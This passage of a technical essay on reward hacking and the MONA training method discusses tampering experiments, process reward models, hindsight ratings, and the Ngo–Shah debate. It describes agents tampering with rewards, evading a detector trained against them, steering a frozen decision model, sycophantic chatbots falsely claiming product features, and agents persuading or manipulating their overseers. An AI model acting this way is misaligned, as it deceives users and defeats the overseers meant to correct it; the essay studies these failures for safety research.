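| Myopic, with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when tampering fell from 78% to 18%. Without decoupling, the myopic agents still moved the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for them. The drop also reflects a switch from reward to approval feedback. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that gains nothing by it. In a second version, based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

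The detector failed much like the ransomware scanner in the story. The detector caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent it had not encountered before. But another agent, trained against the detector, learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards but leaves the agent with an incentive to influence its current approval. Decoupled approval removes the part of that incentive that depends on carrying out the action. It wouldn't have prevented the loan hack, because the tilted summary sways the frozen model when the model reads it as a query. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" because they raise only their own ratings. These actions violate the assumption that c doesn't depend on k, which the researchers acknowledge is too strong for many real settings.

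Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because nobody carries out the query and there is no immediate result to look at. An overseer who rates a click on "Menu" has to imagine the page that would have opened, whereas Shah would show it to them.

### Process reward models in mathematics

A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Most of the early ones were for mathematics, and they differ widely in how much they depend on outcomes.

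Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used human labels for process supervision. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model as scoring correct steps above incorrect and irrelevant ones. The annotators judge the step itself, so their labels depend little on outcomes, as long as they don't check whether the final answer was right. The labels contain only a little foresight, because an annotator who marks a step as correct doesn't estimate how much it helps.

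Human labels are expensive, so later projects such as *Math-Shepherd* (2023) generated labels automatically. Setlur and colleagues explain that in this kind of work, a model completes each partial solution several times, and a step is scored by how often the completions reach the right answer. If 6 out of 8 do, the step scores 0.75. Training the language model Mistral-7B on such scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH problems.

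These scores belong near the bottom of the table, with the agent that finishes its task in a simulator. They lack even the protection that an imperfect simulator gives, because in written mathematics the next situation is just the text so far plus another line. This does little harm as long as the program that checks the final answer is reliable. Using the same method on loan applications would produce the hack that the frozen model allowed.

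Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's reward should measure *progress*, which sounds almost exactly like the definition of non-myopic approval. The difference is that they measure progress by running completions, while a MONA overseer has to judge it beforehand. A *prover*, which is a model that completes the solutions, has a certain chance of success before the step and another after it. Progress is the change:

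A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the prover's chance of success from situation s, and Q(s, a) is its chance once step a has been added.

They point out that a model gains nothing from acting as its own prover, because adding its own progress scores to the outcome reward leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. Subtracting V(s) doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that c dropped out above. A one-step update based on the agent's own progress therefore has the same average as the ordinary policy-gradient update for the final result. An overseer who measured progress this way would completely undo myopic optimisation, recreating ordinary RL without looking at how the actual episode ended.

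Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate prover, which should be neither too strong nor too weak. Suppose a step raises the agent's own chance of solving a problem from 10% to 20%. A prover that makes four independent attempts and keeps a correct one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% before the step and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% after it, so it registers progress of 25 percentage points. A prover with a hundred attempts succeeds more than 99.9% of the time in both cases, so it registers almost no progress. Nor does a very weak prover, because it fails in both cases. In their experiments with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, RL with well-chosen provers gained more than 6% in accuracy over RL with outcome rewards alone and was five to six times as sample-efficient.

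A separate prover has the same safety role as the frozen model in the loan task: it gives the agent a reason to write steps that help another model reach the right answer. But Setlur and colleagues add these scores to the ordinary outcome reward, so the agent also keeps its incentive to prepare its own later steps. They wanted better performance on problems with checkable answers, so they had no reason to remove the outcome reward.

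The outcome-based meaning has since become a standard definition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer, then adds up the rewards of all steps, discounting the earlier ones. Every additional step from a promising position increases that sum. This is the same fault that rewarded tidying the notes before finishing.

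### Step rewards for agents that use tools

Agents that search the web or run commands need step rewards even more than models that solve math problems do. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models, argues that a reward at the end of a long task often gives such agents too little guidance. Developers get step rewards for these agents in several ways, but only some are compatible with MONA.

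*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) considers human annotation too expensive for training a process reward model alongside the agent and suggests two alternatives. One is to have a language model rate each step for signs of good reasoning, such as planning, exploration and reflection, without checking whether the step was accurate. The model belongs with the overseers who predict, as long as it doesn't see what follows the step. However, its ratings measure the style of thinking more than the step's usefulness, so an agent could earn high ratings for elaborate plans that don't help.

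The other suggestion is an *implicit* process reward model, which spreads the final result over the steps. Developers train one language model on outcomes and compare it with a reference model. Apart from a scale factor, the outcome reward is then the sum

log( p(a₁) / p₀(a₁) ) + log( p(a₂) / p₀(a₂) ) + …

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to each step and p₀ the probability from the reference model. A step with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 scores log 4, or about 1.4, and one with 0.1 and 0.2 scores about −0.7. The scores are available immediately after each step, but they come from final results. If setting up mail filters has led to contented customers, the trained model will make that step more likely, and the step will score well.

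The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an example of each approach. In StepTool, a language model rates how well the agent called a tool and how much the call contributed to the task. These ratings can serve as non-myopic approval if the rater judges the contribution before seeing the rest of the episode. PRIME combines an implicit process reward model with the outcome reward and keeps updating the reward model during training, so new outcomes continually affect the step rewards.

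Human labels can also be influenced by hindsight. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human judgements of how effective each step was in about a thousand recorded tasks of tool-using agents. Each record contains the complete task, including everything that followed the step. An annotator who reads to the end before labelling the third step is using hindsight, while one who labels each step before reading on is giving approval in MONA's sense. The same people using the same scale can therefore produce labels at opposite ends of the table, so a developer who wants to reuse a dataset has to find out whether the annotators labelled each step before reading on.

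Good labels can supply MONA's non-myopic approval, but MONA also requires myopic optimization, which means training each step only on its own rating. Policy-gradient training such as StepTool's can still credit later ratings to earlier steps unless the developers prevent it.

### Overseers who learn from past results

Outcomes can also influence approval slowly, through what the overseer learns. Suppose the overseer of the travel agent AI rates every step before anything else happens, but gets a report after each round of 10,000 episodes. The overseer learns from one report that the agent began 200 episodes by "organising the mailbox", and that 98% of those ended without a complaint, compared with 70% of the others. The overseer doesn't know why this step works and hasn't heard of the filter. In the next round they rate the step more highly, and the agent sets up more filters.

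None of these ratings depended on the outcome of the step being rated. But the filters in the first round caused the higher ratings in the second, so the overseer did by hand what ordinary RL does automatically.

In the extreme case, the overseer sets the approval for each step to the average reward that followed it in the previous round. Training then picks the action with the highest

rᴵ(s, a) + E[V_previous(s′)]

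where V_previous is the value function of the previous round's agent. This is the one-step improvement from the proof about the expert, with the previous agent in the expert's place. The expert never changed, so the improvement stopped after one step. Here it continues. If the averages are exact and cover every possible action, the last step of the task is optimal for the measured reward after one round, the last two steps after two rounds, and so on. A two-step hack can come back after two rounds of training, even though each round looks only one step ahead.

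Real overseers would take longer, because the agent has to try the hack by chance before it can show up in the statistics, and the overseer has to notice a pattern among thousands of different steps. The delay gives people time to ask questions, which constant automatic updates like PRIME's don't.

An overseer forbidden to learn from results would reject many good steps, because people rely on experience for a great deal that they can't explain. The agent, meanwhile, has learned patterns from all its training. Showing the overseer the same data may not help enough, because they may not learn everything from it that the agent did. If they accept "it has worked before" as a reason for a step, the agent may have learned something about why it worked that they haven't. Rejecting that reason, however, would leave the agent with no incentive to use some of what it has learned.

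This problem also arises without AI. A manager might try several measures to protect a computer network and keep those after which the attack detector reports nothing. If one measure happens to stop the detector from working, the manager will conclude that the measure protects the network and install it everywhere. The danger is greater with a trained agent because training selects for whatever earns a high rating, so it will find gaps in the manager's understanding more often than chance would.

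### What to update between rounds

Keeping the overseer's knowledge fixed forever isn't practical, if only because the agent changes. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect what the current agent would achieve after the step, so approval has to change as the agent learns. They consider this difficult in practice and perhaps unnatural for people.

The risk depends on what kind of information the update contains. It is fairly safe for the overseer to learn that a booking site shows a success message before checking for free seats, because this is a fact about how the world works, not about which strategies score well. Measuring the agent's skills is also fairly safe if people test each skill separately and judge the results themselves, for example by reading fifty of the agent's letters. Estimating the same skills from the rewards of past episodes is riskier, because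 those rewards already include any gains from hacking.

The overseer can also lower the rating for a hack that somebody has found. This ordinary patching helps only with hacks that people can recognise, but it doesn't add any reward for the ones they miss.

Statistics about which steps precede high rewards carry the most risk. An overseer can still use them by treating a pattern as a reason to investigate and not changing the ratings until they know why it occurs. In the travel example, they would open a few of the organised mailboxes and find the filter. One drawback is that the agent won't learn helpful steps whose benefit nobody can explain. Another is that an investigator who settles for the theory about tidy inboxes will still approve the filter.

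Replacing the overseer with a more capable AI rater raises the same question about the rater's own training. If the developers train the rater with RL on the measured reward of finished tasks, it learns to give high ratings to steps that lead to a high reward, and the agent learns to propose those steps. Each of the agent's updates is still myopic, but the agent and the rater together pursue the measured reward much as a single agent would under ordinary RL.

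## When the overseer is poorly informed

An overseer who doesn't see results will sometimes misjudge a step even when nobody is trying to mislead them. They may lack a fact that the agent has, or not see where a plan leads. The harm this does depends partly on what people's ratings contain, which researchers had studied for years before MONA in experiments where people taught agents by praising and criticising the agents' actions.

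### What people's ratings measure

A designer who turns praise and criticism into rewards has to decide how far ahead the agent should count them. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied which discount factors led agents to perform well on the task the trainer meant to teach. The tasks ended when the agent reached a goal, and the agents planned with a model of the environment, treating the trainer's feedback as the reward.

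People lean towards giving positive reward. With little discounting, an agent may then do best by going round in circles and collecting praise without ever reaching the goal, which Knox and Stone call the "positive circuits" problem. Suppose a trainer gives 0.2 on average for each step of a loop and 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the task. Circling forever is worth

0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ)

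and this is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.8. With γ = 0, as in myopic optimisation, the agent compares 0.2 with 1 and heads for the goal. Knox and Stone's experiments indicated that human reward needs heavy discounting in tasks of this kind. In a follow-up, Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, separate them from tasks that go on indefinitely, where an agent has no ending to put off.

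So people's ratings seem to work better as judgments of single actions than as points to add up, perhaps because the ratings already take the future into account. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines this for people who compare two short recordings of an agent and say which they prefer. Developers often assume that people prefer the recording in which the agent collected more reward. Suppose one recording shows the travel agent AI reading the wedding invitation and the other shows it guessing the date. The reward comes with the ticket, so neither recording contains any, and the assumption implies that people should have no preference.

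The rival assumption is that people prefer the recording with the better decisions. It measures a decision by its *optimal advantage*:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q* is the expected return if the agent takes action a and acts perfectly afterwards, and V* is the expected return if it acts perfectly from the start. The best action always scores 0, and every worse action scores less. If reading the invitation leads to success 80% of the time and guessing does 30% of the time, reading scores 0 and guessing scores −0.5.

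Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues work out what happens if people judge in the second way while developers assume the first. The developers learn the optimal advantage function, mistake it for a reward function, and use it as one. The researchers study this mistake as a possible reason why the usual assumption works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

The mistake would help MONA, because an agent that picks the action with the highest optimal advantage acts perfectly without looking ahead. If the ratings are exact, a longer horizon does no harm either, because a perfect policy collects 0 in total and any worse policy collects less. But if the trainer rates every action 0.1 too high, each extra step adds 0.1, and an agent with a long horizon has a reason to keep going in circles. The same error doesn't affect a myopic agent's choices.

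The formula assumes that people can tell how good each action is. Someone who mistakenly thinks the invitation is out of date will sincerely prefer the recording with the guess. Farquhar and colleagues note that these studies don't focus on reward hacking and call them complementary to their own.

### Ratings that change as the agent improves

Teachers also adjust their standards to the pupil. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that the scores people give an agent depend on its current behaviour. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the strategy this allows, in which a trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticises the same action once the agent can do better.

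MacGlashan and colleagues built this into a training algorithm called COACH. It treats a person's feedback on an action as the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would do on average under its current policy. They used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and reported that the algorithm settles on a policy that small changes can't improve. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that they prove converges.

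Moving standards matter for approval when developers reuse old ratings. Suppose the travel agent AI can also ask the customer for the date, which succeeds 60% of the time because good trains sell out before he answers. At first the agent guesses in 90% of its attempts and asks in the other 10%, so its average chance of success is 33%. Later it reads the invitation in 90% of its attempts and asks in 10%, for an average of 78%. An overseer who rates each step against the current average gives these ratings:

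| First step | Chance of success | Early rating | Late rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the date | 30% | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| Ask the customer | 60% | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| Read the invitation | 80% | not yet tried | +0.02 |

Every number is accurate, and the order within each column is right. If the agent trains only on current ratings, nothing goes wrong. But suppose the developers save money by training a rating model on the whole archive, which has equal numbers of early and late ratings for asking. The model learns an average value of (0.27 − 0.18) / 2 = 0.045 for asking and only 0.02 for reading, so it rates bothering the customer above reading.

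Rating the resulting chance of success would have avoided this, because 0.8 is more than 0.6 in either period. If all the ratings come from the same stage of training, one-step training works the same whether the overseer reports the chance or the change in it. In an archive that combines ratings from different stages, that choice can affect which action is rated higher.

### Letting raters see the consequences

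These studies suggest that people do use foresight when they rate, but the foresight can be very poor. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers and found that training on ratings given at the end of the conversation made the advice steadily worse.

The chatbots advised customers on which product to buy, which restaurant to choose or which online course to take. In each conversation, the chatbot had a table of three options, each with a price and eight features. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. The customer then picked an option or bought nothing. Liang and colleagues call the true benefit to the customer "utility". It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any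 suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 gets 0.8.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer during training and said which of two conversations it preferred. In one version it judged straight after the conversation, and in the other it first saw a simulation of what happened next, for example that the new television didn't have 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to talk to chatbots trained in one way or the other. Participants gave one rating straight after deciding whether to buy and another after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

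| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| *Simulated customers (Llama-2-7B)* | | |
| Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| *Human participants (Llama-3-8B)* | | |
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

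The chatbots trained on immediate ratings did more harm than good, even though their simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Their utility was below 0, which is what a chatbot would score if it always talked customers out of buying. In one example, no television had 8K resolution. The model trained with hindsight said so, but the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. The human participants rated both chatbots nearly the same until they learned what they had bought.

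The customer's rating depends on what they believe about the product, and most of those beliefs come from the chatbot. Liang and colleagues define the *foresight value* of a conversation as the utility expected under the customer's beliefs after it, and the *hindsight value* as the utility expected under a model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as input. A false promise raises the foresight value directly, but it can affect the hindsight value only through the purchase that follows, which it usually makes worse.

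For the same reason, the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. If it gets some products wrong, it gets them wrong whatever the chatbot said about them, so the chatbot can't gain by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues checked this by having the small model they were training simulate the outcomes itself. The utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 without simulation.

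The simulation does have to run for long enough. If it stops N steps after the conversation, the measured difference in utility between two chatbots can be wrong by up to

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty. Buying a television is an easy case, since one look at the screen settles the matter.

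Training on uninformed ratings also hurt performance outside shopping. Before this training, Llama-3-8B scored 57% on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers. It scored 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight.

One smaller result is encouraging for overseers who lack hindsight. People's foresight was useful as long as the chatbot mostly told them the truth. Liang and colleagues found that human participants' immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot that had learned with hindsight, but they found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

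### Whether overseers should have hindsight

MONA rules out the remedy that worked here. Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang and colleagues that sycophancy is a single-step hack, whereas their own concern is the multi-step hacks that hindsight makes possible. They point to their loan experiment, where the agent learned to steer a frozen model whose decision served as the approval. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to keep outcomes out of the ratings and to fight single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight.

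Both sides have evidence, but it comes from different situations. The shopping chatbot has finished its work when the customer decides, so it has no later steps for an early step to prepare. The outcome also measures what the designers want, which is whether the customer got a suitable television. In the loan task, the outcome was a match with a label that rewarded using nationality, so scoring the summary in hindsight rewarded that fault too.

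The travel agent AI is more like the loan task. An overseer who sees a simulation of the evening after the purchase finds a happy customer and rates the mail filter highly. A defender of hindsight can fairly object that the simulation should run until the wedding, when the customer arrives late and the filter's rating falls sharply. The longer simulation would catch this hack, but it would also reward any trick that keeps the customer happy until after the wedding, so the overseer has to be sure that nothing important comes to light after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues name complex processes with many stages as a limitation of their method.

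In the shopping task, the designers could also have informed the rater without hindsight. The chatbot could look up the television's resolution in a table that the customer couldn't see, and a rater with the same table would have recognised the false claim immediately. Much of what hindsight supplied was therefore knowledge about the present, which MONA allows an overseer to have. If the missing fact lies in the future, such as whether a new course will be well taught, the designer has to choose between a rater who guesses and a signal that contains outcomes. Hindsight looks like the better choice when the agent has no steps left and nobody disputes the outcome. For long tasks, the loan result is evidence against hindsight, though neither paper compares the two approaches on a long task.

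### Noisy approval and no approval

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the overseer's foresight by adding normally distributed noise, with standard deviation ε, to the exact approval. The exact approval is the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. The more noise they added, the less consistently the agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended. Agents with noisy approval needed a longer optimisation horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance without any hacking.

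Small errors can do a lot of harm here because good and bad steps differ so little. Each step costs 0.01, so a step towards finishing and a step away from it lead to situations whose values differ by about 0.02. If the two ratings have independent errors, the better step gets the higher rating with probability

Φ( 0.02 / (ε√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 92% for ε = 0.01 and 50.6% for ε = 0.9, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

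Such errors can also make an agent waste steps. Suppose an agent has to take five steps forward along a corridor, and the errors are the same each time it visits a square. At the first square where the ratings favour going back, the agent steps back to a square where they favour going forward, and it moves between the two until time runs out. It reaches the end only if the ratings favour going forward at all five squares, which happens 66% of the time with ε = 0.01 and 3% with ε = 0.9.

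Farquhar and colleagues also tried setting the approval to zero everywhere. The agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9, where the noise was nearly as large as the reward for a box). The researchers say this fits their view that myopic optimisation provides the safety and approval provides the competence.

That explains why agents without approval were safe and incompetent, but not why noisy approval was worse than none. A likely reason is that a short-sighted agent without approval gains nothing by moving a box unless the hole is within reach. With noisy approval, it pushes boxes wherever the random numbers happen to be high. Sometimes a box ends up in front of the camera, and from then on the agent earns more task reward by pushing in both boxes.

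An overseer who has no idea which step is better may therefore do less damage by rating all of them equally than by guessing, though equal ratings leave the agent with its existing habits. People's errors are also less random than this noise. Someone who doesn't understand what the camera is for will misjudge every step near it in the same direction, and the experiment doesn't test that kind of error.

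### Approval learned from examples

Real overseers often judge badly because they have seen too few examples. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* imitates this with its classifiers trained on recorded episodes. Heath tried 512 and 2,048 examples, and training runs of 768, 1,536 and 3,072 steps. In some runs he also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting them so that, for example, about 70% of the actions they rated as 70% likely to be intended were in fact intended.

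The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps with calibrated approval from 512 examples. The agents with exact approval reached 99.9% intended behavior, but they trained roughly 650 times as long. Because both the quality of the approval and the length of training differed, these two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

The agent's average return on the intended goal was −0.363. If it earned 1 point in 11.9% of the episodes and nothing in the others, its step penalties must have averaged 0.48 per episode, which corresponds to 48 of the 50 steps allowed, so it mostly wandered until time ran out. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, which this agent managed in only about one episode in eight.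 He leaves open whether MONA kept the agent safe or the approval was too weak to teach it anything.

Most settings had only a single run, so luck may also have affected the results. The best result came from the smaller set of examples and the middle length of training, which is odd if more examples or longer training reliably helps. Running learned approval for a million steps and exact approval for 1,536 would make the result much easier to interpret. If exact approval also reached only about 12% after 1,536 steps, the classifiers would not be the cause of the low result.

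### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

Better examples won't help an overseer who lacks a fact that the agent has. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states what is needed. Call the true usefulness of an action U(y) and the overseer's rating B(y). Rewarding the agent with B(y) is as good as rewarding it with U(y) if the rating is an *efficient* estimate relative to the agent. Roughly, this means that the agent can't predict which actions the overseer will overrate:

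E[ B(y) − U(y) | everything the agent knows ] is the same for every action y

The overseer may be wrong about every action and still meet this condition. Suppose they use the timetable to rate the 8:15 train at 0.8 and the 9:40 at 0.7. If the 8:15 is sometimes late for reasons nobody could foresee, the agent can do no better than follow the ratings. But suppose the agent has read in the customer's mail that engineering works will delay the 8:15, so the correct ratings would be 0.4 and 0.7. The 8:15 still earns more approval, so training rewards the agent for ignoring what it knows, even though it hasn't told the overseer anything false.

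Arbital warns that the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent has information about how it arrived at its proposal that can take a great deal of work to reconstruct. For example, if a modest program is supposed to paint an original picture and instead copies an obscure one, a far more intelligent judge might have to search through every picture in the world to find the source.

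The overseer only needs to understand the facts that bear on the agent's choice, not everything that goes on inside the agent. In the train example, that means one message about engineering works. But somebody has to find that message among thousands, and the overseer doesn't know to look for it.

### Rejected plans and mixed plans

A poorly informed overseer also rejects good ideas. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies the design with a physics argument that people can't follow. They can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, which makes their judgement depend on outcomes again. Or they can refuse because they don't understand it, but then they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

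This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the results of a plan the agent never learned to follow. If the overseer gives the 9:40 train a low rating because they don't know about the engineering works, the record will include delayed customers on the 8:15 but nothing about the 9:40. In ordinary RL, the agent would try the 9:40 now and then and find out that it was the better choice.

Overseers can also disagree about which plan to follow. Suppose the wedding is as easy to reach by train as by hire car. One team rates first steps, and 60% of its members prefer buying a train ticket. Another team rates second steps, and 60% of its members prefer booking a car. More ratings don't help, because the majority in each team stays the same. The agent learns to buy a ticket and then book a car every time, although no member of either team would have recommended doing both. An ordinary agent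 whose task reward fell as total cost rose would learn to drop one of the two, because the extra expense would count against the first step as well.

Under MONA, the second team has to notice the problem. If its members can see that the agent has already bought a ticket, they will rate the hire car as a waste of money, and the agent's steps will again form a coherent plan. This works less well if the first step was a mistake that nobody can undo. If the agent bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, the second team can only approve the best remaining way to get to the wedding, and its disapproval of the ticket doesn't affect the reward for the step that bought it.

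## When the agent can game the approval

Training teaches an agent to exploit any mistake by the overseer that raises its ratings. Myopic optimisation doesn't prevent this, because it still rewards the agent for making the current step look good, as the theorem about control incentives implies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a human rater think its action will lead to something desirable.

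MONA removes the incentive to influence the overseer for the sake of higher ratings on later steps. Suppose sending a friendly message wastes a little time, which lowers that step's rating by 0.05, but puts the overseer in a good mood, which raises each of the next ten ratings by 0.02. Without discounting, ordinary RL credits the message with −0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.15, so the agent learns to send it. Myopic optimisation counts only the −0.05, so the agent learns not to send it. But if the message raises its own step's rating, both kinds of training reinforce it.

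Lindner told Filan that if developers rely on long-horizon RL, he is significantly more worried about multi-step hacks than single-step ones, because he expects multi-step hacks to be more severe and much harder to fix. MONA targets multi-step hacks, but whether it also produces a useful agent depends on how easily the agent can fool the overseer within one step.

### How a step can look better than it is

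The simplest way to game approval is to agree with the overseer. Someone who believes that trains before nine are always late will tend to rate a later train highly, whatever the timetable shows. If later trains earn higher ratings on average, training makes the agent choose them more often, even if it doesn't understand the belief or intend to flatter anybody. An agent that can tell who is rating it can learn what each overseer likes. If the company assigns overseers at random and hides their identities, the agent benefits only from agreeing with opinions that many of them share.

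The agent can also attach persuasive reasons to a step. This does little harm if a good argument raises every rating by the same amount, because the order of the actions stays the same. The trouble starts when arguments help bad steps more than good ones, as in these invented ratings:

| First step | Rating without reasons | Rating with the agent's best reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Read the wedding invitation | 0.70 | 0.75 |
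| Set up the mail filter | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Reading the invitation obviously helps, so arguing for it adds little. Setting up the filter makes no sense until the agent says the filter will keep the inbox tidy before a busy trip. With these ratings, a myopic agent that writes its own explanations learns to set up the filter.

Lindner acknowledged to Filan that a superhuman system might find ways to make a hack look good, but said that MONA gives it no incentive to do so. That is true of the reward the hack brings later, but a myopic agent still gains 0.5 in the step's own rating by explaining the filter well. Lindner also expects the strategies a system discovers by default to look bad to people. This is plausible for an agent that simply acts, but less so for one that argues for everything it does.

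A step can also earn a high rating because the overseer imagines a better future than the one that will come. Filan gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which an AI develops chemicals and happens to find one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving the AI a thumbs up. They treat this future thumbs up as a good sign and give one now. A slightly more toxic chemical earns a slightly higher rating, so training pushes the AI toward more toxic chemicals.

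Lindner admitted that he couldn't say why this wouldn't work in the story. He thought the outcome had leaked into the approval because the overseer was predicting their own future rating. He added that foresight still has an advantage, because someone who sees in a simulation that they will take a chemical and then approve of it may become suspicious, while someone who gives the rating after taking it is already under its influence. This advantage depends on the overseer judging the imagined future by their present standards, which the overseer in the story failed to do.

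### A novel with propaganda in it

Filan's story grew out of Richard Ngo's 2020 argument against myopic training. Several of the 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI that Hubinger (2020) compared involve some form of myopic training. Ngo thought it made training much harder, because the overseer has to predict an action's consequences, when observing them would be easier. He could not find a clear safety benefit to justify the added difficulty.

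Part of his case is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the total score that a myopic agent gets for action a in situation s. Ngo pointed out that ordinary RL would favour the same actions if its reward were

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the last term is the best score available there. Take the example with tests and code, again without discounting. The thorough tests scored 0.8 and the best function for them 0.6, so R is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the tests. The trivial tests scored 0.6 and the best function for them 1.0, so R is −0.4. Adding the reward for the function gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for the thorough tests and −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6 for the trivial ones. Ordinary RL now prefers the thorough tests by the same margin as myopic optimisation did.

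Ngo concluded that myopia makes no inherent difference to which behaviour training favours. Shah replied that nobody who already had good approval would want to convert it. The agent can learn directly from the ratings which step is better, but after the conversion it has to work this out again from later rewards. The conversion also requires more knowledge than giving the ratings does. The overseer didn't need to know that trivial tests make a score of 1.0 possible to give the 0.6, but whoever arrives at −0.4 has to know this, which means they have found the hack.

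Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. He imagined an agent that writes bestselling novels but may submit only one paragraph at a time, on the assumption that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate its supervisor. The agent plans a good novel whose paragraphs together contain a lot of pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor judges how useful the first paragraph is by predicting the rest of the book. The supervisor reads the propaganda in that prediction, is influenced by it, and rewards the first paragraph slightly more. This reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate its supervisor, even though training optimized only one step ahead.

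The supervisor might try to predict that the book will contain propaganda without predicting the sentences themselves. But Ngo asked how they would then know that the propaganda isn't part of what will make the book sell. They would have to analyse it closely enough to understand its effect on readers. If they can't predict the later text that closely, they also can't reward plans that depend on details. Ngo thought this would severely limit the agent in engineering, where the supervisor of a rocket project must know which bolts the rocket will need months later. He considered it possible but unlikely that a prediction could be precise enough to specify the bolts and still too vague to convey the propaganda.

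Shah's main reply at the time was that a slightly wrong reward can make a catastrophic plan worth pursuing, but a slightly wrong approval rarely does so unless the overseer thinks each part of the plan is good. He mentioned a well-known agent that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to go round in circles to collect points. A person rating its individual moves wouldn't have approved of the circles. Shah also thought that people judge most actions by habits and rules of thumb, without imagining the outcome. Ngo answered that this may be enough for simple tasks, but that nobody knows the value of an action in a novel strategy without predicting where it leads. They agreed that this was their main disagreement.

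When Filan brought up the novel, Lindner accepted that the manipulative agent could be optimal even under myopic training, but objected that training would probably not produce it. A training algorithm makes many small changes to a model, each of which has to raise the reward the model gets now. Ngo's example instead begins with an agent that already plans ahead and aims to influence its supervisor.

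Lindner's reply works well for hacks that are worthless until complete, but less well for persuasion, which comes in degrees. If a paragraph that hints at a flattering view of AI gets 0.01 more reward, training can reinforce the hint and then a slightly stronger one, even if the agent has no plan. In the loan experiment, the agent probably learned to steer the frozen decision-maker this way.

Ngo's example is most convincing if the overseer is an AI model that writes out the rest of the novel before rating the first paragraph. A human editor who reads only that paragraph can't imagine the exact wording of page 200, so that wording can't affect their rating, but they can still tell whether the opening is promising. An editor who recognises a better opening than they could have written can teach the agent something, even if they can't judge how a clue in chapter one will matter in chapter thirty.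 Ngo would say, perhaps rightly, that such an editor can't train a great novelist.

MONA therefore gives the overseer no special protection from being persuaded by a future they experience in advance. The more closely the overseer follows the predicted future, the better they can judge ambitious plans, but the more the agent can influence them. The MONA experiments don't test this trade-off, because the raters in the two language tasks judged the text in front of them and predicted little or nothing.

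### Whether agents would learn only to please the judges

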